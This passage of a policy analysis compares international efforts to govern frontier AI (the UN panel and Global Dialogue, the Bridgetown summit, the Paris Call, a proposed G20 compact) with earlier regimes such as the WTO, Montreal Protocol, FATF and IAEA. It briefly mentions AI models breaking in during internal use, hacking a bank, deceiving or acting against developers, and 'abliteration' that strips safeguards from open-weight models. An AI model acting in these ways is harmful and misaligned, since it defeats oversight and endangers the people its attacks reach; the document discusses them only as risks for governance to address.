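But a treaty gives a body only the powers its members write into it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organization aims to promote cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". Neither this description nor the press reports mention a right to inspect developers, set binding limits or punish a member. The plans Outlook Business lists cover training, research partnerships and sharing open-source models. These plans are useful to countries that want to catch up in AI, but they do little to restrain a frontier developer.

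The membership is also a limitation. China appears to be the only signatory with leading frontier developers of its own, and Beijing already has all the authority it needs over them. The United States is not among the reported members, so even a much stronger agreement would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. (The rivalry between the two countries is an obstacle to any wider treaty as well.)

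### How a ministry's other work shapes enforcement

In both countries, the enforcing ministry had another job before it began to regulate AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was already responsible for controlling information online, and the system it built to regulate AI mostly checks the content that models generate. South Korea's science ministry promotes the country's technology industry. A senior ministry official said more than 80% of the AI Basic Act's provisions are about developing the industry, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*.

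The ministry's budget shows the same priorities. For 2027 it plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, puts the ratio at 224 to 1. During the September debate on slowing AI development, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said Korea was in no position to slow down. A minister with those views may be reluctant to stop a Korean model the week before launch, especially if public money helped pay for it.

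South Korean law protects the institute's existence, but not its influence over the ministry it belongs to. If British or American legislators write their institutes into law, they also need to say what happens after a bad test result. They could, for instance, require the ministry to respond publicly within a few days and to explain why if it decides to do nothing.

Keeping the institute separate has advantages. As in Britain, companies may be more candid with testers who cannot fine them, and the institute can work with the international network on methods without turning every discussion into a regulatory negotiation. Its work is also closely linked to enforcement, at least in law. Because a decree sets the conditions for Article 32, the government can lower the computing threshold without asking parliament, and it could probably use the institute's tests to decide which models are dangerous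 enough for the article to cover.

### The week before launch in Seoul and Beijing

If the Korean institute found that a model gave serious help with cyberattacks, it could warn the science ministry at once. Until at least January 2027, the ministry could investigate a danger that had not yet hurt anyone only by treating it as an exceptional case. It would then have to decide that the model met all three conditions and that the developer had broken its duties. A company that had assessed the risk and submitted its results might argue that it had complied with the law. If the ministry ordered it to stop, the company could ignore the order and risk a $20,300 fine. A Korean developer would probably comply anyway, because it depends on the government's goodwill and often on its money, but an American one might not.

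In China the CAC could refuse to register a new service or suspend an existing one, and a Chinese company would almost certainly obey. But the agency might not know about the danger, since its tests concentrate on content. The association's researchers could warn it if the developer had let them see the model. Officials would also have to act before the developer published the model's weights, which Chinese companies often do.

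## The UN process, the Paris Call and the proposed Manchester Compact

Most countries have neither a frontier AI developer nor a law like those of the EU, South Korea and China, so they depend on what other governments decide. The United Nations is the obvious place for them to seek a say, because every country has a seat there.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Within three weeks in November 2026, France gathered signatures for a declaration on frontier models, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety, and Burnham proposed an agreement among the G20 countries. None of these efforts has yet produced a binding rule.

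### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution in August 2025 without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both bodies to civil uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they write a report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, along with shorter briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond.

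The UN secretary-general recommends 40 candidates for the panel from an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose their financial and other interests. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. These rules make the panel more representative than any of the summits' inner circles, but they limit the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, to two members each.

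The United States objected to the panel itself. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the proposed members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. But American companies hold much of the evidence the panel would most like to see, and the resolution gives the panel no right to demand any of it.

In its first findings, in June 2026, the panel nevertheless warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. A brief in November recommended that countries test models in their own languages, since models are often less capable and less safe in them. The institutes' joint tests had produced similar findings about safety.

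### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The UN created it partly because 118 countries had taken no part in the main international initiatives on AI, according to the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025). The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the countries there had never joined a discussion on AI before.

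Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, it called for shared terminology, compatible incident reports and comparable risk classifications before the 2027 session, and for steps towards mutual recognition of tests. But the session did not have to decide on any proposal. Its formal product is a summary that the two chairs write and governments do not negotiate, so nobody can hold governments to it.

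The second session, in New York in May 2027, should go a little further. Its chairs will consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will contribute to a wider UN review of digital policy, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

The General Assembly could not have given either body binding powers over companies or states, because its own resolutions are only recommendations to governments. The UN Security Council, which discussed AI on September 23, 2026, can bind every member state when it acts against a threat to peace. But the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia can each veto its decisions. A binding decision on frontier models would therefore require that the United States and China, the two governments with the most control over the developers, at least not veto it.

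### The Bridgetown summit

On November 23, 2026, Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The UN expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that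 cannot do this alone.

A text called a "framework" could be binding or voluntary. The UN's climate treaty is a framework convention that binds the states that joined it, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a guide that any company may ignore. Guterres has in mind something closer to the NIST guide. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, three days before the summit. Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that they would make different choices.

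The framework currently commits nobody, and governments have not promised to negotiate it, since the organizers planned no negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the hosts' closing statement as a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

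Independent oversight is the most ambitious and least clear part of the proposal. An overseer could review governments' policies with little more than their cooperation, but to test frontier models before release, it would need either the developers' consent or national laws that gave it access. Guterres's list suggests that he wants models evaluated, but he does not appear to have said who would evaluate them.

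The summit was more concrete about capacity. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries access to a basic level of computing power. Guterres also wants a global fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but no donor has publicly come forward. For a small country, a team that can recognize an AI-enabled attack may be more useful in the next few years than a theoretical right to inspect OpenAI.

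Mottley wanted something stronger. She agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a model in an emergency. She would make the switch "a condition of the sale". A government can write that condition into its own contracts, and a parliament could require it for private customers. But Barbados is a tiny market, and a developer could decline to sell there. The switch would also stop only the use of the model in Barbados, so an agent run from another country could still attack the bank.

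### The Paris Call, clause by clause

Two weeks before Bridgetown, Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Governments and companies jointly signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government published the text on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

#### Evaluation

The signatories commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a public repository, using a standard format.

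The repository could be quite useful because outsiders currently struggle to compare different developers' test results. But each signatory can decide what counts as sensitive, and the most alarming results are the most likely to qualify.

Signatories "recognize the role" that the international network of safety institutes can play in making methods and results easier to compare and more accessible in different regions. They do not give the network a budget, a deadline or access to any model.

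#### Responsibility

The strongest sentence in the text commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. Those authorities set or recognize the standards. In the EU, the AI Act already requires this of developers. The United States has no binding federal standards for frontier models, so the sentence adds little there.

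Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These qualifiers leave developers about as much discretion as the Seoul commitments did.

The promise about shutdowns is better. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop any model within their control, "including during training and internal use", which is relevant to the summer's break-ins. But each company decides when to shut down its own models, and the mechanisms are useless once a developer has published a model's weights. The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", the removal of safeguards from such a model, but they propose no remedy.

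Governments commit to less. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. They do commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, which would require some countries to change their employment law.

#### Incident alerts

The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they promise only to recognize the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This would not commit a developer to tell anyone if it discovered a break-in by one of its models, or found dangerous hacking abilities a week before a release. The clause is disappointing after a summer in which governments learned of some incidents from the press.

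### No deadlines and no sanctions

The French presidency's announcement gives no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the signatories did not agree on shared limits for risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the contents, but he told Global News that without regulators and people to follow up, "it will never work" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

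The Paris Call is weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments in that it contains no deadline for companies and no request for danger thresholds. But it covers some things that those commitments left vague, such as the shutdown mechanisms and the public repository.

The first list of signatories had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also names ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI. By November 23, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

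The published texts also differ slightly. The French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. Treaties have an official text and an official keeper of signatures partly to avoid such confusion.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. An earlier appeal from Finland and Norway, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, has wider support among governments. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had backed it by November 20.

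### Macron's market-access condition

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. This is the most promising idea to come out of the Paris Call, since it would give a voluntary text consequences. But a signature alone would be a poor condition, because a company can sign with almost no effort and signing reveals little about its models. A legislature would have to turn the principles into duties that a regulator could check. It would have to replace "as appropriate" with a list of cases in which a developer must admit outside testers, and someone would have to set the threshold above which a model is too dangerous to sell.

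France could not do this alone, because the AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU market and a member state generally cannot add its own conditions for the same models. The EU would have to amend the Act, which requires the Commission to propose the change and the European Parliament and a majority of member governments to agree. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months and mostly eased the Act's requirements.

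Putting the Paris principles into the Act's Code of Practice would be quicker, but companies do not have to sign the Code. A rule about training or in-house use might also go beyond what the Act covers, so the best clause in the Paris Call would be among the hardest to enforce this way.

Either way, Macron needs the Commission, so its apparent absence from his meeting is strange. ABC Color lists representatives from the UN and the OECD among the participants, but none from the EU.

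Each signatory outside the EU would need its own law, and they may not all want the same one. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. A condition that applies equally to Mistral and Meta is much easier to defend at the World Trade Organization than one that seems designed to keep out American companies, though the US government might retaliate in either case.

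Governments could start by attaching conditions to their own spending, which usually requires no new statute. Canada, for example, announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere in the autumn of 2026. It could make the Paris principles contract terms in such investments, and other signatories could do the same when they buy AI services. The terms would not reach developers that don't need government business, but developers that accepted them would face consequences for a breach.

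### Burnham's four guardrails

On November 30 Burnham told senior members of the House of Commons that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, to agree on a Manchester Compact on AI safety. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and host the group's leaders in Manchester on November 27 and 28, a few days after Guterres's year ends.

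10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

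The second and third could become legal powers to demand information and to inspect. The first is a goal that no developer can yet guarantee, and the fourth is too broad to enforce. None of them sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, or a penalty for continuing. This omission is surprising because Burnham's main worry is an AI system that builds its own successor.

Britain's AISI, which still has no powers of its own, may supply the details. It is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The standards may be the most valuable part of the plan, because if they define precisely what a developer must measure and report, governments could copy them into national law whether or not the compact succeeds.

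Commentators disagree about Burnham's influence. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes one who sees a chance for Britain to broker between larger powers, and another who thinks its leverage depends on building far more data centres. Burnham has a short record on AI, which was a side issue for him when he took office in July.

### How the G20 decides

The G20 has no charter or permanent secretariat. Each year's host leads the negotiations, and the leaders issue a declaration by consensus, so any member can insist on weakening a sentence it dislikes. Because the declaration is not a treaty, a Manchester Compact in that form would be another voluntary commitment.

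The G20's advantage is that it includes both the United States and China. If those two governments agreed on even one threshold for dangerous models, they could enforce it at home against nearly every leading developer.

The United States does not appear to have taken a public position on the compact, but its record is discouraging. It refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, voted against the members of the UN panel, and has long opposed what it calls centralized global governance of AI. But it has signed its own accord with developers that overlaps with the second and third guardrails. Burnham's best chance of winning US support is probably to present the compact as a way for countries to recognize each other's audits without creating a new international body.

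The other members could go ahead without the United States. In November 2025 it boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the leaders who attended issued a declaration anyway. That worked well enough for subjects such as debt and climate change. But a compact on frontier AI without the United States would have no direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, except through access to the other members' markets.

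The G20's earlier promises have had mixed results. In 2009 its leaders pledged to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, but many of their governments still pay them. The 2017 Compact with Africa is the closest precedent in name. About a dozen African countries promised reforms to attract private investment, and G20 members promised to support them. The compact has kept officials talking and some reforms moving, but it has no penalties, and its effect on investment is hard to demonstrate.

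The global minimum tax went much further, from a political agreement to binding law. In 2021 G20 leaders endorsed a plan for large multinational companies to pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate, and the EU, Britain, Japan and others then legislated for it. The rules let these governments collect extra tax from the local branches of companies whose home countries had not joined, which is close to what Macron wants for AI. But after the United States threatened to retaliate, the participating governments exempted American multinationals from much of the system in January 2026.

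## Five earlier forums and what became of them

World trade rules, the ozone treaties, the campaign against money laundering, and nuclear inspections are all older than the minimum tax and, like it, began with weak arrangements and later gained real force over governments. A fifth forum, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, became a permanent organization but still cannot compel anyone. In all five cases the obligations fell on states, not directly on companies.

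### World trade: a court that one member could close

In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They meant it to be part of a larger International Trade Organization with a proper system for settling disputes. That organization was never created, but GATT still governed much of world trade for the next 47 years.

When one country accused another of breaking the rules, a panel of independent experts could judge the case. But every step required consensus, including the accused country's agreement, so that country could block the panel's formation, the adoption of its report, and any retaliation by the winner. *The Creation of the Multilateral Trade Court* (Elsig and Eckhardt, 2015) describes how the European Community used this veto in the early 1980s to hold up reports for long periods after it lost cases to the United States over pasta, canned fruit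 and citrus.

The United States pressed hardest for change, and it expected to benefit. In the 1980s it won 94% of the rulings in cases it brought and a third of those in cases against it, about twice the average for a defendant. The Community won only 8% of its cases as a defendant and at first wanted to change very little. In 1988 Congress passed a trade act that encouraged American officials to impose sanctions unilaterally. Other governments began to see binding rulings as a way to restrain the United States, and the Community came to agree. Negotiators started work in 1987 and settled the main points by 1992, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995.

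The WTO's founders reversed the consensus rule for disputes. Members adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so rejection practically never happens. Three members of a seven-person Appellate Body hear each appeal, and their report takes effect in the same way. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner may suspend trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs.

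A former GATT official told Elsig and Eckhardt that he could hardly believe the United States had accepted the Appellate Body. Steger (2015) writes in *The founding of the Appellate Body* that the negotiators did not intend to create a court and gave the new body only one sparse article. Nearly all of them wrongly expected appeals to be rare.

They also left one old veto in place. Members still appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so any government can block an appointment. The United States first did this under President Obama, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, and under President Trump it blocked every new appointment. On December 10, 2019, two judges' terms expired, leaving only one of the three judges needed to hear an appeal, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable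 to Hear* (2020).

A country that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case, so the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 such appeals. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that one came from the United States, which appealed in February 2026 against a ruling on its clean energy tax credits.

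On November 24, 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. The United States argues that the judges created obligations members had never accepted and says it has identified 56 examples, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

The system still partly works. By October 2026, members had brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The EU, China, Brazil and others have set up an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among them. Many countries also choose not to appeal, so that a ruling can take effect.

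Even at its strongest, the WTO could not annul a national law. It could only authorize the winning country to retaliate, which favours large economies. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept its restrictions.

The United States accepted binding rulings when it expected to win most of them, and withdrew its support when it disliked the results. This is the most useful part of the history for AI, because the United States might also accept binding tests of frontier models if it thought American developers would pass more easily than Chinese ones, and might abandon them just as quickly. Anyone designing such a system should therefore look for vetoes in routine procedures, such as appointing inspectors and approving budgets.

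The WTO's dispute process is too slow for frontier AI. Its rules allow about a year for a case with an appeal and normally up to 15 months more for the loser to comply, so a government could wait about 27 months before it may retaliate. A frontier model would be obsolete by then. Trade disputes also usually concern a published law or tariff, whereas a developer can keep a dangerous model secret. Higher tariffs can put pressure on a government, but they cannot undo the public release of a model's weights.

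### The ozone layer: from a vague promise to a ban

The ozone treaties changed much faster. In March 1985 governments concluded the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which required members to take "appropriate" measures but didn't specify any. The governments agreed to share research and set out how they could later add protocols with specific duties. Scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, but they had shown this only in the laboratory.

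Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was far lower than anyone had predicted, as Capital Chemist recounts. In September 1987, two and a half years after the convention, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, shows that DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, once negotiations were under way. The common assumption that manufacturers already had substitutes, and so had little to lose, is therefore wrong. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they were worth developing only if the law forced every customer to switch. American manufacturers also expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the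 same ones.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) used trade bans to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They later applied similar bans to some products that contained the chemicals. Non-members were exempt if they proved that they followed the protocol's rules. A country therefore could not profit by refusing to join and attracting CFC factories.

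Poorer countries had caused little of the damage and had more urgent problems. The protocol gave those that used few of the chemicals ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay for their transition. A committee of 14 states runs it. At its third meeting, the committee rejected all the work programmes submitted by the UN and other agencies because it found them confusing and overlapping. The fund's biggest replenishment so far was just under $1 billion, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*, and UNEP's *OEWG48* (2026) reports an estimated need of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029.

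The protocol's most unusual feature is a procedure called adjustment, which lets members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote. That vote must include a majority of developing members and a majority of the rest. The new limit binds every member six months after official notice, even those that voted against it. Members used this procedure to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which, like most treaty changes, binds only the states that ratify it.

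Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer should recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). Compliance has been imperfect. In the 1990s, industry estimates suggested that up to a fifth of CFCs in use came from the black market. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

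The adjustment procedure would suit AI because the thresholds for danger will change as models improve. Members could agree once on the principle and then update the numbers by vote. Six months' notice would be too long, though, since OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about half that time. The trade rules resemble Macron's plan to make market access conditional on the Paris principles. They would work if the members controlled most of the customers, chips or models. If the United States stayed out, a ban on trade with non-members would mainly deprive the members of American AI.

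DuPont's change of mind is a less reliable guide. Like DuPont, AI developers may prefer one international rule to strict domestic rules that their competitors avoid. But DuPont could sell a safer chemical for the same refrigerator, while an AI developer would have to offer customers a less capable model or release it later. Safeguards might serve the same purpose as the substitute chemical for some risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks, but they would not help if the danger came from the model acting against its developer's wishes.

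Velasco and colleagues credit part of the protocol's success to its clear scope. The protocol lists chemicals and sets a limit in tonnes for each. Nobody can yet measure a model's ability to deceive its developer that precisely.

### Money laundering: a public list without a treaty

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty, to stop criminals from hiding money in the banking system. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

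The FATF checks compliance by peer review. Officials and experts from other countries read the laws of the country under review, visit it, and question its ministries, police and banks. They rate both the country's rules and how well those rules work in practice. The FATF or one of its regional partner bodies then debates and adopts the report. A country with serious weaknesses gets about a year to make progress. If it does not make enough, it may go on the "grey list" with a plan of reforms and deadlines. The "black list" is for countries that do not cooperate.

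The FATF took years to develop this system. It began naming uncooperative countries in 2000, eleven years after its creation, and added terrorist financing to its work within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001. A new round of reviews started in late 2025 and will last nearly six years.

The grey list carries no official sanction, but it puts pressure on countries through foreign banks, whose own regulators may penalize them for handling dirty money. A bank may decide that checking every payment from a listed country costs more than the business is worth. EU law adds to the pressure by requiring extra checks on transactions with countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's.

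Researchers disagree about how much a listing reduces a country's inflows. The weak controls that put a country on the list might deter investors anyway, and banks may react during the review, before the FATF publishes anything. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) try to isolate the effect of publication by comparing flows just before and just after a listing. They also compare each country's flows over several quarters with an estimate of what they would have been without the listing. They find that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. After delisting, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships.

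Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall in inflows. Several older studies found little or no consistent effect, but they used yearly data, which can easily hide a sudden drop. The recent evidence that a listing hurts, especially in developing countries, is therefore fairly convincing, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Listing also changes laws. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) finds that grey listing has driven successful reforms as countries work through their action plans. Fear of being listed can have an effect even without the economic damage. According to La Trobe University (2024), businesses and civil society groups have sometimes used the threat of economic harm to press their governments to comply. It is harder to show that the reforms reduce crime,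 since a government can pass a model law and rarely enforce it. Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim to measure the effect on crime.

Governments could copy peer review for AI quite quickly because it needs no treaty. Officials from several countries could examine how another government supervises its frontier developers, what it does when a test goes badly, and whether its testers see models before release. They could then publish their ratings. The safety institutes already have some practice comparing each other's methods.

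A public list would need others to act on it, as banks do. Insurers, cloud providers and large corporate customers could do this, but they have little reason to avoid a poorly supervised developer unless their own regulators could punish them for doing business with it. Very few countries host frontier developers, and the United States, which hosts most of them, would be the hardest to pressure. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the country has never been on the grey list, and investors can hardly avoid the country that issues the dollar. Customers who want the best models would have similar trouble avoiding American AI.

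### Nuclear inspections: what Iraq changed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology under international control. At first, it could inspect only the facilities and materials that a state had agreed to submit. States often agreed because the country supplying a reactor required it. A state could accept inspections at one reactor and build another without them.

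The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, closed part of this gap. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's controls on all nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union, though Cold War rivals, drafted much of the treaty together because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

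In practice, inspectors mostly checked what governments declared, counting nuclear material at known sites and comparing it with the records. Iraq belonged to the treaty and received regular inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency's inspectors had been visiting for years.

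The agency already had the right to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. When it did so in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and threatened to leave the treaty. North Korea left ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006.

In 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq, the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on much more than its nuclear material, such as its uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force. But each state decides whether to accept it, and several countries with nuclear programmes, including Brazil and Egypt, have not.

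The IAEA cannot impose penalties, but its board can report a state to the Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions later that year. Inspections also depend on the host state's cooperation, which Iran suspended in 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

An inspector who sees only the models a developer declares will miss a stronger one used in-house, much as the agency's staff missed Iraq's hidden programme in the other buildings at Tuwaitha. The early inspections also suggest a way to begin without a treaty, since a country that exports AI chips could make inspection a condition of sale.

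Detection would be much harder for AI. Enriching uranium takes specialized equipment and leaves traces that a cotton swab can pick up years later. A large training run needs a data centre that outsiders can find by its size and electricity use, but they cannot tell what the computers are training. After training, someone can copy the weights onto a few disks.

The treaty's bargain is an even poorer fit. It places the strictest duties on countries without nuclear weapons and exempts the five nuclear powers, which accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. If governments copied it for AI, the exempt countries would presumably be the United States and China, where most frontier models are, and inspectors would have full access only in other countries.

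### Helsinki: a permanent organization without binding authority

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe started with the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. Western governments wanted promises on human rights and freer travel, and each side got part of what it wanted.

For 15 years the conference, like the AI summits now, had no permanent staff. Diplomats met at follow-up conferences in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, some of which lasted years. The text still had effects that its Soviet signatories had not expected. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague formed groups to document how their governments broke the human rights promises in the text, and Western diplomats read out their findings at the follow-up meetings. The authorities jailed many of the dissidents.

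The conference also produced inspections. At Stockholm in 1986, the members promised to announce large military exercises in advance and to admit foreign inspectors within 36 hours of a request, without a right to refuse. The promise was political and had no legal force, but American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. This is the best evidence among the five cases that a voluntary text can secure access that governments normally deny. It worked because both sides feared a surprise attack, and because a government that refused inspectors would have seemed to be planning one.

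After the Cold War, leaders meeting in Paris in 1990 gave the conference a secretariat and other permanent offices. It became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) on January 1, 1995. It now has 57 members, thousands of pages of commitments and a respected record of observing elections. But it still has no founding treaty in force, and it takes nearly all its decisions by consensus.

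That left it vulnerable when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and broke the most basic promises in the Final Act. Russia refused to renew the mandate for the organization's hundreds of monitors in Ukraine, and the mission closed within weeks. The members also repeatedly failed to agree on a yearly budget.

Of the five forums, this one most resembles the AI summits, because both rest on leaders' declarations that cover many subjects and bind nobody. Its history suggests that a secretariat alone would not give the summits legal powers. Dissidents did much of the monitoring that governments could not. Employees who report safety problems at AI companies might play a similar part, at less personal risk, if the law protects them.

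The comparison is limited because the Final Act covered governments' own conduct. A government can order its army to admit inspectors, but it may have no such authority over a private laboratory.

### Why some of them gained force

| Body | Demand information | Inspect without consent | Set mandatory standards | Stop an activity | Punish refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Panels can ask, and members "should" answer | No | Yes, in its treaties | Can only recommend a change | The winner may retaliate, unless the loser appeals into the void |
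| Montreal Protocol | Yes, yearly data | No | Yes, some by majority vote | Members must end production themselves | Trade limits and loss of privileges |
| FATF | Through peer review | No | In practice, though not in law | No | Banks avoid listed countries |
| IAEA | Yes | Yes, within agreements that a state has accepted | Yes, for states under its agreements | No | Can report a state to the Security Council |
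| OSCE | Members promised to exchange military data | Members promised to admit inspectors | No | No | No |

None of the five forums can stop a dangerous activity directly. Even the Montreal Protocol relies on each government to close the factories on its territory. An international body for AI would probably have the same limit, so national regulators would still need the power to stop a model.

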